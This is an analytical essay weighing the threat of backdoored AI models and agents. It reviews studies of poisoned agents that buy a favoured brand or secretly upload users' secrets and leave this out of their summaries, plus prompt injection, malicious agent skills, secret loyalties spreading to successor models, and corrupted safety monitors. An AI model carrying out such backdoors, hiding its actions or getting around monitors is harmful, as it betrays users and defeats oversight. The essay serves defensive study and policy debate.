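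An intelligence agency is the attacker most likely to find a backdoor worthwhile. It can pay skilled people for years, has many possible targets and has less to fear from courts. It could tamper with a widely used model, or its government might pressure a developer to do the same. But an agency with that much access could often put ordinary malicious code in the software around the model and gain control of the whole computer, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

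A weight backdoor is therefore most likely to be worth the extra trouble when the agency wants to change the model's own decisions. It might want a military image classifier to overlook a certain vehicle, or a coding model to write subtly flawed code for one customer. A weight backdoor could also work on a computer with no internet connection, where a stolen password may be useless, as long as the trigger can appear in the images or text the model processes. Stricter checks on ordinary code would make weight backdoors more attractive to a state, while a reliable way to inspect weights would make them less attractive.

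## Do AI agents make backdoors more dangerous?

AI agents make backdoors more dangerous because a model with tools can respond to a trigger by running a command, making a payment or changing a program. This makes a working backdoor more valuable to an attacker. But anyone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to give it orders without a backdoor. A backdoor in the model's weights is most useful when the trigger occurs in the victim's ordinary work, or when the attacker wants the behaviour to last.

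### A backdoor that buys sneakers

A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent works in a loop. It reads the request, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe each step roughly as

$$a_i \sim \pi_\Theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(a_i)$$

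Here $q$ is the user's request, $a_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$ together with the reasoning behind it, and $o_i$ is what the agent reads afterwards, such as a list of search results. The model, with weights $\Theta$, gives each possible action a probability based on the request and everything that has happened so far. A trigger can therefore be in the request or in anything the agent reads.

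Yang and colleagues built backdoored shopping agents that favored Adidas. Suppose a customer asks for white sneakers in size 42. A clean agent searches the shop, compares the results and buys the best match. In one backdoored version, the trigger was a request for sneakers, which made the agent add "Adidas" to its first search and choose only from that brand. In another, the agent searched normally, and the trigger was an Adidas product among the results. The agent then bought the Adidas pair even if another would have suited the customer better.

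In both cases the customer gets a pair of sneakers and may suspect nothing. The attacker doesn't have to deliver a secret phrase, because people buy sneakers every day. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can trigger such a backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker profits.

The researchers retrained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on examples of several agent tasks, about 350 of them shopping tasks, and added up to 50 poisoned examples. They then tested the model on 100 requests for sneakers.

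| Poisoned examples | Success with trigger in the request | Success with trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the top row is a baseline, since a clean agent sometimes behaves the same way by chance. The backdoor also made the agent worse at matching the customer's wishes. When the trigger was in the results, its average score for this was 40, compared with 55 for a clean model trained on the same additional requests. A customer who checked the purchases carefully might have noticed.

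A backdoor can also leave the final result correct. Yang and colleagues taught an agent to prefer one of three translation tools. The translations were still right, but whoever ran that tool could have read every text the agent sent it.

### How many poisoned examples an agent needs

Later experiments used newer models and more harmful payloads. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to do customer service for an online shop and to browse websites. The backdoor was designed to make the agent send private information to a remote server when it encountered a trigger.

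In the customer-service test, the researchers added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. The browsing agent's backdoor began to work at 225 poisoned examples and worked 99% of the time at 454, which was 1% of the training data.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied this threshold more systematically by training 161 versions of a model with 4 billion weights. No version trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor reliably, regardless of the amount of clean data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. As Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

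The thresholds of 100 and 750 come from different tasks and training methods, so neither is a general rule. Chance also matters near the threshold. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The sudden jump that Boisvert and colleagues saw between 80 and 100 examples may partly be due to chance.

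An attacker can also use too many poisoned examples, which can make the model misbehave without the trigger. In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, such misbehavior stayed below 2% of requests in only 7 of 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, compared with 31 of 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

The choice of trigger also made a large difference. Boisvert and colleagues hid a natural-looking piece of text in a web page, and it worked 98% of the time when 5% of the examples were poisoned. A string of random identifiers of the same length worked only 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues also had more success with a meaningful file path than with rare punctuation. Meaningful triggers are harder for defenders to spot because they look less strange.

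Further training did little to remove the backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues retrained heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a poisoned agent for completing clean tasks. Its success at those tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked on nearly 100% of triggered tasks. The trigger never appeared in this training, so nothing discouraged the agent from responding to it. In these experiments, the attacker supplied poisoned examples of agent work directly, which is much easier than getting poisoned web pages through all of a developer's training.

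### An action missing from the agent's reply

People who use agents often read only the final summary of what the agent did. Pallakonda and colleagues showed how little users can learn from that summary. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completed programming tasks by running commands, and made two versions of each. One version gave a year before 2026. The other gave 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's passwords and keys to an outside address. The address didn't exist, so nobody's secrets were at risk.

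The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights on both sets. The models ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was in 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier. None of their replies mentioned the upload under normal settings, whereas the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result. The backdoored models had learned not to mention the upload from training examples in which the researchers had inserted a command but left the reply unchanged.

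A date is a convenient trigger because every computer supplies it. A tester could expose this backdoor by setting the clock forward, but would have to think of trying that. Pallakonda and colleagues note that a region, an account or a topic could work just as well.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack triggered by topics the attacker chose. When a user asked about one of them, the agent looked up what it had stored about that user and sent it to the attacker's server, hidden in what looked like an ordinary search request. The server's answer could steer the agent towards collecting more. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the triggers worked more than 94% of the time across three models in tests with invented users.

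That analysis calls the experiment strong evidence "of feasibility but not of prevalence". The researchers used 2,500 generated examples for each trigger pattern. Their agents could both read stored personal information and contact a server the attacker controlled, a combination of abilities that a company can avoid giving an agent.

A harmful action has to pass through a tool, so a defender can also inspect it there. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that screens every command before it runs. A small classifier flags dangerous commands, and a language model then checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms.

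The perfect detection rate covers only one payload, an upload of secrets to a suspicious address. Boisvert and colleagues had much less success with general-purpose safety filters. In one browsing test, the better of two filters reduced the attack's success only from 92% to 85%. A monitor trained on commands may suit the job better, but it would need testing on many different payloads before anyone could rely on it.

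### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts hostile instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it can work even if the attacker has never had access to them.

Prompt injection removes much of the reason to plant a secret trigger phrase. An attacker who can place a trigger phrase, such as the one used in the Codex CLI demonstration, in a document can put an entire instruction there instead. If the instruction fails, the attacker can rewrite it the same day, while changing a backdoor means training another model and persuading people to use it.

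Boisvert and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison. They imagined a developer who lets a large "teacher" agent browse the web and trains a smaller "student" agent on recordings of its work. An attacker who controls some of the web pages can hide instructions in them. If the teacher obeys, its mistake enters the student's training data as an example to follow. The researchers then measured how often the student obeyed the same hidden text:

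| Task | Before training on the teacher's recordings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 41% | 92% |

The poisoned training made the same injection far more reliable, but part of the increase may have come from the student getting better at carrying out any instruction. On the browsing test, it completed 0.6% of ordinary tasks before training and 16% afterwards. A student trained on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison. The test also used small models, so its results are weak evidence of how often injection works on the leading commercial agents.

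A filter on the training data might stop this attack, since the recordings contain the hidden instructions in full. The best of four filters caught 69% of the poisoned browsing examples without flagging any clean ones. That would leave over 370 poisoned examples in the data. The other browsing backdoor began to work at 225 and became reliable at 454.

A weight backdoor has two advantages over prompt injection. The trigger can be an ordinary date or product name, so an input filter has no hostile instruction to detect. The trigger can also appear without the attacker's help, so the backdoor may work inside a company whose agents never read outside text. Templates can offer some of the same advantages, as timdedid's "What is" trigger showed, and so can an agent's memory. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) reports that, in agents built on a GPT model, triggers carried over into later steps in 78% of attacks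 through memory, 60% of attacks through tools and 44% of attacks on planning.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits all of these attacks. An agent that can contact only approved addresses can't send a password file to a stranger, whatever caused it to try. If it runs in an isolated copy of a project, it can't delete the original. A company can require a person to approve each payment, although Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to stop reviewing an agent's actions once it has worked well for a while.

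Restricting an agent's permissions does less to prevent harm that the agent can do through its assigned task. A shopping agent must be able to buy shoes, so restrictions won't stop it from choosing the wrong pair. A coding agent must be able to write code, and it needs no further access to insert a subtle security flaw. Isolating the agent protects the computer it works on, but not the people who later run the flawed program.

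### What attackers put on ClawHub

In practice, some attackers have used malicious add-ons for AI agents. ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent run commands and handle files on its user's computer. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Malicious skills on ClawHub stole login details, gave attackers remote control of computers or used agents to mine cryptocurrency.

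Koi traced 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, so the figure is good evidence that one group thought skills were worth the effort, but it shows little about how many others did. In a wider search, another company, Snyk, classified about 900 skills as malicious, roughly 20% of those it examined. The Next Web doesn't explain how the two companies' definitions differ or give the number of victims.

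Skills suit an attacker because the agent carries out much of the attack. Once an agent selects a malicious skill, nobody has to click a link or open a file, and the skill has whatever access the agent has, according to The Next Web. Some agents also install skills automatically, so a single malicious skill can spread to all of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

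To demonstrate such a theft, the security company Mitiga published a skill on another registry, skills.sh, in February 2026 and artificially raised its download count and reputation score. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the skill was presented as a testing aid but copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server, leaving the audit log empty. This was a test by researchers, like PoisonGPT and unlike the ClawHub campaign.

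None of the ClawHub skills that The Next Web describes changed a model's weights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a skill can lie dormant until a particular situation arises. An inspector can still read its text and code. Thieves have little reason to train a backdoored model as long as registries let strangers publish skills and agents run them. But Koi's audit covered only skills, so it can't show whether anyone was also tampering with the models that use them.

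### Secret loyalties

The strongest argument that agents will make weight backdoors worthwhile concerns the companies that build AI. Tom Davidson and his co-authors warned in 2025 that someone could train an advanced model to secretly serve one person or group, and use it to seize power. Researchers call this a secret loyalty. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which links a trigger to a fixed payload, such a model would recognise many kinds of opportunity to help and choose how to do so.

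AI companies increasingly use their own models to write the software that trains the next ones. A disloyal model could tamper with that software or with the training data so that its successor had the same loyalty. If each successor did the same, an insider who corrupted one model could influence all the later ones and, through them, the businesses and governments that use them.

Developers' own figures suggest that a backdoored model would have plenty of access to code. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite large technology companies that attributed 25–30% of their new code to AI, and Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of the code he contributed in December 2025. Cherny is probably not a typical user. Neither figure shows how carefully people check the code, which matters more to a saboteur than whether AI wrote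 it.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 by Chinese intelligence officers. The officers break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and then flood public code sites with poisoned material that can pass the filters. The coding agent trained on this material adds subtle flaws only to American software. Nine months later the company discovers the backdoor, and nobody can tell which of the code the agent wrote in the meantime is safe.

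The scenario is hypothetical, and its trigger could give the backdoor away, because an American developer would probably test the agent on American software and might notice the flaws. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this and suggest a secret phrase or a combination of triggers instead, but someone would have to place the phrase in the target's code. They also say that such attacks "are already occurring in the wild", but the public evidence doesn't establish the claim they cite, that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1.

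Researchers have begun to build simple forms of secret loyalty into models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party in a limited range of situations. Poisoned examples made up about 3% to 12.5% of their training data. The loyalties escaped black-box audits, which only put questions to the model. They are closer to ordinary backdoors than to the strategic loyalty Davidson warns about, which would need a model that could plan over long periods for the party it secretly serves.

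*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour could have come from ordinary training or instructions, so it doesn't prove that somebody planted a loyalty.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives some reasons for optimism, although its author expects the risk to become serious within a few years. A loyalty planted partway through a year of training has to survive the remaining months. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a hidden master, so the models can check each other's work. There are also few plausible masters, perhaps 25 people of high concern and up to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training, so auditors can test for loyalty to each one. If auditors catch the person responsible,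 that person can be locked out before the next model.

Inheritance from one model to the next is also less certain than the argument suggests. Suppose each new model has a 30% chance of losing the loyalty or exposing it, an assumed figure. The chance that it lasts through five generations is then

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

An attacker may not need five generations, of course, and a more capable model might become better at passing the loyalty on.

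Intruders and insiders also leave traces. A reply titled *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points to logs, training data and records of code changes. It cites an exercise in which auditors identified a model's planted goal after finding the training data that produced it. A company can search its own records for such traces, an advantage it lacks with a model downloaded from a stranger.

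These defences are weakest against the people who control them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* argues that good monitoring could confine a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but that an attacker with access to training could corrupt the monitor too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who work with a foreign intelligence service. A senior executive with the authority to change both the model and the rules for checking it could be even harder to stop.

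## Is the threat overrated or underrated?

People who call the threat overrated usually mean that attackers are unlikely to use weight backdoors soon, while those who call it underrated usually mean that an attack could do great damage or that defences need more money now. These claims can all be true, so part of the argument is about what "overrated" and "underrated" mean. But the two sides also disagree about facts, especially how well laboratory attacks would work outside the laboratory.

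### Attacks that failed when retested

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) made a strong case in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that published results exaggerate the danger. They retested several attacks on image classifiers, including two backdoor attacks, under the same conditions.

Both were "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker changes only the pixels and leaves every label correct. In the stop-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, by contrast, anyone checking the data could spot the poisoned photographs, because they showed stop signs labelled "speed limit".

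Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake dogs with a small patch for cats. The "hidden trigger" attack starts from a photograph of a cat, $x_b$, and one of a dog with the patch, $\tilde{x}_t$, and looks for a new image

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_t) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_b \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features the network extracts from image $x$, and the condition keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The new image still looks like a cat and has the correct label, but its features resemble those of a dog with the patch. A network trained on enough of these images learns to classify patched dogs as cats, even though the patch never appears in the training data. The other attack distorts the cat photographs to make their normal features harder to use, then adds the patch, so that the network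 is more likely to rely on the patch.

The researchers first copied the original experiments as closely as they could. They then switched to ordinary training practices, such as randomly flipping and cropping the images, and limited how much the attacker could change each pixel. These are the attack success rates on a standard set of small photographs:

| Test | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
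|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
| Adapting a network the attacker has | 5% | 10% |
| Adapting a network the attacker hasn't seen | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Training a network from scratch | 1% | 2.7% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many poisoning methods "do not pose a practical threat", but that some recent ones were concerning. One newer attack, which makes a network misclassify one chosen image without any trigger, succeeded 26% of the time even when the network was trained from scratch.

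The best reply is that the test restricted the attackers. It left out the cruder method of Gu and colleagues, which changes the labels. A contractor who labels the data or anyone who trains the model could use that method. The low success rates therefore apply mainly to outsiders who can alter pictures but not labels.

Research on defences has a similar problem with realism. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the vast majority tested their defences only against attackers who control the labels. It warns that this creates "a false sense of security", because a defence may fail against clean-label attacks. The clean-label attacks in the 2020 tests were weak, but that isn't very reassuring if attackers have better ones and few people have tested defences against them.

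Backdoors are sometimes easier to detect than attackers claim. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that backdoors designed to hide in a model's inputs and internal features still left conspicuous neurons that a defender could find by examining the weights. The same paper also presents a way to make common attacks more resistant to such defences.

### A quarter of a billion phones

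*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examines federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, each train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes.

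Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices, which would be 250 million phones for an app with about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention a price of about $25 for a physical device, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. They argue that a realistic attacker could feed bad data to at most 0.1% of the devices, or break into 0.01% of them and directly alter what they send. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, and someone who controlled that many could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

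With these lower shares and a server that simply averages the changes, the jointly trained models had the following accuracy:

| Task | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers call plain averaging "highly robust", which seems generous for a method that lost ten points on handwriting. They also report that it was the only method that real applications used at the time. A simple limit on the size of each device's changes worked much better. If a change $\nabla$ is larger than a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks it:

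$$\nabla \leftarrow \nabla \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \nabla \rVert_2}\right)$$

With such defences, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests.

But the study measured attempts to make a model worse for everyone, not backdoors. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the table can't show how many phones an attacker would need to plant one. The argument about the cost of controlling phones still applies, because planting a backdoor also requires phones.

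### Sunglasses work, earrings don't

A trigger that works as a digital pattern might fail as a real object, because angle, light and distance vary. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) by photographing ten volunteers wearing seven kinds of object. They trained face-recognition models on the photographs, labelling the poisoned ones as somebody else.

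In one network design, stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape and a bandana each worked as triggers at least 98% of the time. Clip-on earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the models relied mostly on the middle of the face. The researchers write that every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but the tape reached only 81% in another of their three network designs. Four published defences didn't work as expected, including Neural Cleanse, one of the tools that missed BadBone.

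This is much better evidence than the single photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it. A sceptic can still object that the attacker had to poison 15–25% of the training data, a share that few outsiders could reach. But the training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so 15–25% was roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones. The experiment was too small to show whether the number or the share matters more. If it is the number, an attack on a large face-recognition system might be feasible, but if it is the share, almost nobody except an insider could carry one out.

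*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes later experiments in which traffic cones and shop-bought T-shirts served as triggers for object detectors. In the cone experiment, poisoning the training data with digitally edited pictures produced a backdoor that responded to real cones, so an attacker may not need to photograph the trigger many times.

Defenders have made some progress too. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tested a method for identifying triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat in a backdoored network. The real trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying out many objects.

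### Which results language models have overtaken

The older tests on images are a poor guide to language models, because web text has no separate labels. An attacker who writes a poisoned page chooses both the trigger and the words that follow it, so the restrictions that weakened the clean-label attacks barely apply.

Schwarzschild and colleagues warned that the share of training data an attacker poisons is a poor measure of the attacker's power. Souly and colleagues later supported this for language models by planting a backdoor with 250 documents. Experiments that needed to poison a quarter of the training data therefore can't show that language models are safe.

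In the 2020 tests, the attacks also did badly against most networks the attacker hadn't seen. But Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents without using any details of the model's design or later training, and their file-path backdoor was still present in the finished agent. This removes one reason to dismiss web poisoning, although they needed about half a million documents and used a generous measure of success.

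A newer argument for calling the threat overrated is that planting a backdoor damages the model too much for anyone to use it. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models with the usual cheap methods. The models became easier to jailbreak, and their scores on a truthfulness test ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than before. The researchers argue that such models are unlikely to be used, and that backdoor research doesn't match the threats that matter.

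That may be true of a careful company, but many people download models without auditing them. Scores on three other standard tests also barely moved. Hu and colleagues saw much less damage when they planted the backdoor early in training. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command. The damage that Hughes and colleagues saw may therefore come from cheap retraining rather than from backdoors in general.

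Sceptics can also argue that developers would filter the poison out. Two recent experiments make this less reassuring:

- Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes research on a model trained to have the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of the murderous robot instead. The model had worked out both the trigger and the behaviour for itself, so a filter looking for examples of the bad behaviour might find nothing to remove.
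- *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes an attack that got past "unrealistically strong" defences applied to the training data. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. The attack can plant backdoors and works across different families of models.

The *Terminator* model learned its backdoor in a later, narrow stage of training, which outsiders usually can't access, so these results are more worrying for a company that buys training data from contractors than for one that fears poisoned web pages.

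It is also unclear whether web poisoning gets harder or easier as models grow, since Graf et al. and Hu et al. found opposite trends. Testing both teams' payloads on the same large models could settle much of this disagreement.

### Who would want to do it?

An attack can work in the laboratory and still be rare in practice because few people want to carry it out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this argument after reviewing supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. One of its main complaints is that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, so it isn't clear who would want to do the same thing for real.

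*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that real attackers normally can't see inside the intrusion detection model they are attacking. That obstacle is much smaller for backdoors, since anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and test the result in private.

The best answer to the argument about motive is the timdedid case of November 2026, in which somebody apparently did want a model that attacked its user after a trigger phrase. But that person put the trigger in a chat template, which supports the sceptics' view that attackers prefer easier methods. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* takes a middle position, concluding that research is often too generous to the attacker but that all the kinds of attack it examined are relevant to systems in use.

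### Building defences before the first attack

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues for working now on a danger that is mostly in the future. Its author worries about secret loyalties and thinks poisoning could be catastrophic only once AI is much more capable than it is today.

The main reason to start early is to let teams practise. One team would plant a backdoor and another would try to find it, and both would improve before the stakes were high. Some defences also have to be in place before training starts. If research shows that defenders can win only with a complete, tamper-proof record of the training data, a company has to build the recording system before it trains the model.

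Early work matters more if people use a model for years. A software company can often fix a known flaw with an update, but the maker of an open-weight model can't remove the copies already on users' computers. An attacker can also find new uses for a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the agent fetched a script from a fixed address, so an attacker could change what the backdoor did long after the model's release.

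The strongest objection is that early defences may not work against later attacks. TrojAI's detectors often did worse on unfamiliar models, and nobody knows what the first serious attack will look like. Forethought wrote in its January 2026 note that questioning a model could probably expose a secret loyalty, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a paper from the same year, described loyalties that escaped this kind of test. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, though it also suggests that early experiments can find weaknesses while they are still easy to fix.

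The note's author suspects that leading AI companies can't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with an altered one. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need to poison any data, and the remedy would be ordinary information security rather than a new detector. The author would devote about 5% of the research effort to companies that can't prevent such swaps, 55% to companies that can but don't record their training data, and 40% to companies that do both.

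### A few models behind many products

If thousands of products use the same model, one backdoor could reach all of them. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability" because its power "lies upstream". Unlike propaganda, which has to reach its readers, poisoned data can affect people through a search result or an analyst's software without their ever seeing it.

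ekr (2026), in *AI security policy*, a working draft, adds that using a model means trusting whoever made it, even when the model runs on one's own computer. The draft therefore wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models.

The counterargument is that a few popular models are also easier to guard than thousands of obscure ones. To see how concentration affects the risk, suppose that each model has a 0.1% chance of acquiring a backdoor in a given year, independently of the others.

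| | Everyone uses one model | 100 models share the users equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model gets a backdoor | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Share of users exposed by one backdoor | 100% | 1% |
| Average share of users exposed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a popular model is as likely to be backdoored as any other, relying on one model instead of many makes backdoors rarer but far more damaging, and the average damage stays the same. But attackers would try harder to reach a popular model, and its maker would spend more on protecting it, so the average could rise or fall. Even if it doesn't change, someone who fears a national disaster has good reason to worry about relying on one model.

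### Nothing to see

The third reason to think the threat is underrated is that a successful backdoor leaves no obvious sign. Microsoft says backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), the researcher Farhad Abtahi calls data poisoning a less-discussed threat to patient safety. Manipulated data could steer a medical system towards unsafe results while hospitals concentrate on its accuracy, privacy and fairness.

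Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is supposed to do. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger would, but it is harmless. A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms. Even when they knew the attacker's aim, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two other methods never recovered it.

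A lack of reported attacks is not evidence of hidden ones, and many payloads eventually have to do something visible. An agent that uploads passwords, for example, has to contact another computer, which a network log can record. A slightly slanted medical recommendation would be far harder to notice.

Defenders can also secure a model's supply chain instead of searching its weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real issue is integrity, meaning whether anyone has tampered with the model. It responds to a claim by the software company Semgrep that models can't be audited because nobody can read their weights. The article proposes a verified record of where the model came from, training that others can repeat, and seals that reveal later changes. Banerjee also treats secret modification as an integrity problem, separate from keeping a model's weights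 confidential.

A seal would reveal whether someone had altered a model on its way to the customer. It wouldn't reveal that the maker had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the maker would seal the poisoned model too. Repeating the training wouldn't help either if both runs used the same poisoned data.

### What people mean by "threat"

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once the word "threat" is clear, as with the "real" threat in IARPA's final report that nobody had seen in the wild. Other sources use the word in at least four ways:

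| Source | Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Physical triggers pose "a serious real-world threat" | Whether an attack can work |
| *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* | It is unclear who would carry out many of the published attacks | Likelihood |
| INSS | Poisoning is a strategic vulnerability | Possible harm |
| Forethought | Research should start before attacks become catastrophic | Priority for spending |

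Likelihood and harm both affect priority, but so does how well a defence works. If $p$ is the chance of an attack in a year, $H$ the harm it would do and $r$ the share of that risk a defence removes, the defence saves on average

$$p \times H \times r$$

per year. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. A defence that removes half the risk saves $5 million a year on average, so it is a bargain at $1 million, even though there would probably be no attack for centuries. If it removes only 2% of the risk, it saves $200,000 and isn't worth the price. A sceptic who puts the chance of an attack at 0.01% would reject even the better defence, which would then save $500,000.

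These figures are invented, but they illustrate why spending on a defence should depend on how well it works as well as how likely and harmful an attack would be. Someone who thinks an attack very unlikely may still want to pay for a good defence, and someone who fears a disaster can reasonably refuse to buy a detector that misses most backdoors. Limiting an agent's permissions and checking where a model came from are easier to agree on because they also help against more common attacks, such as prompt injection or ordinary malware. They can be worth the money even if nobody ever plants a backdoor in a model's weights, whereas the value of a detector for hidden triggers depends mostly on the threat from backdoors.
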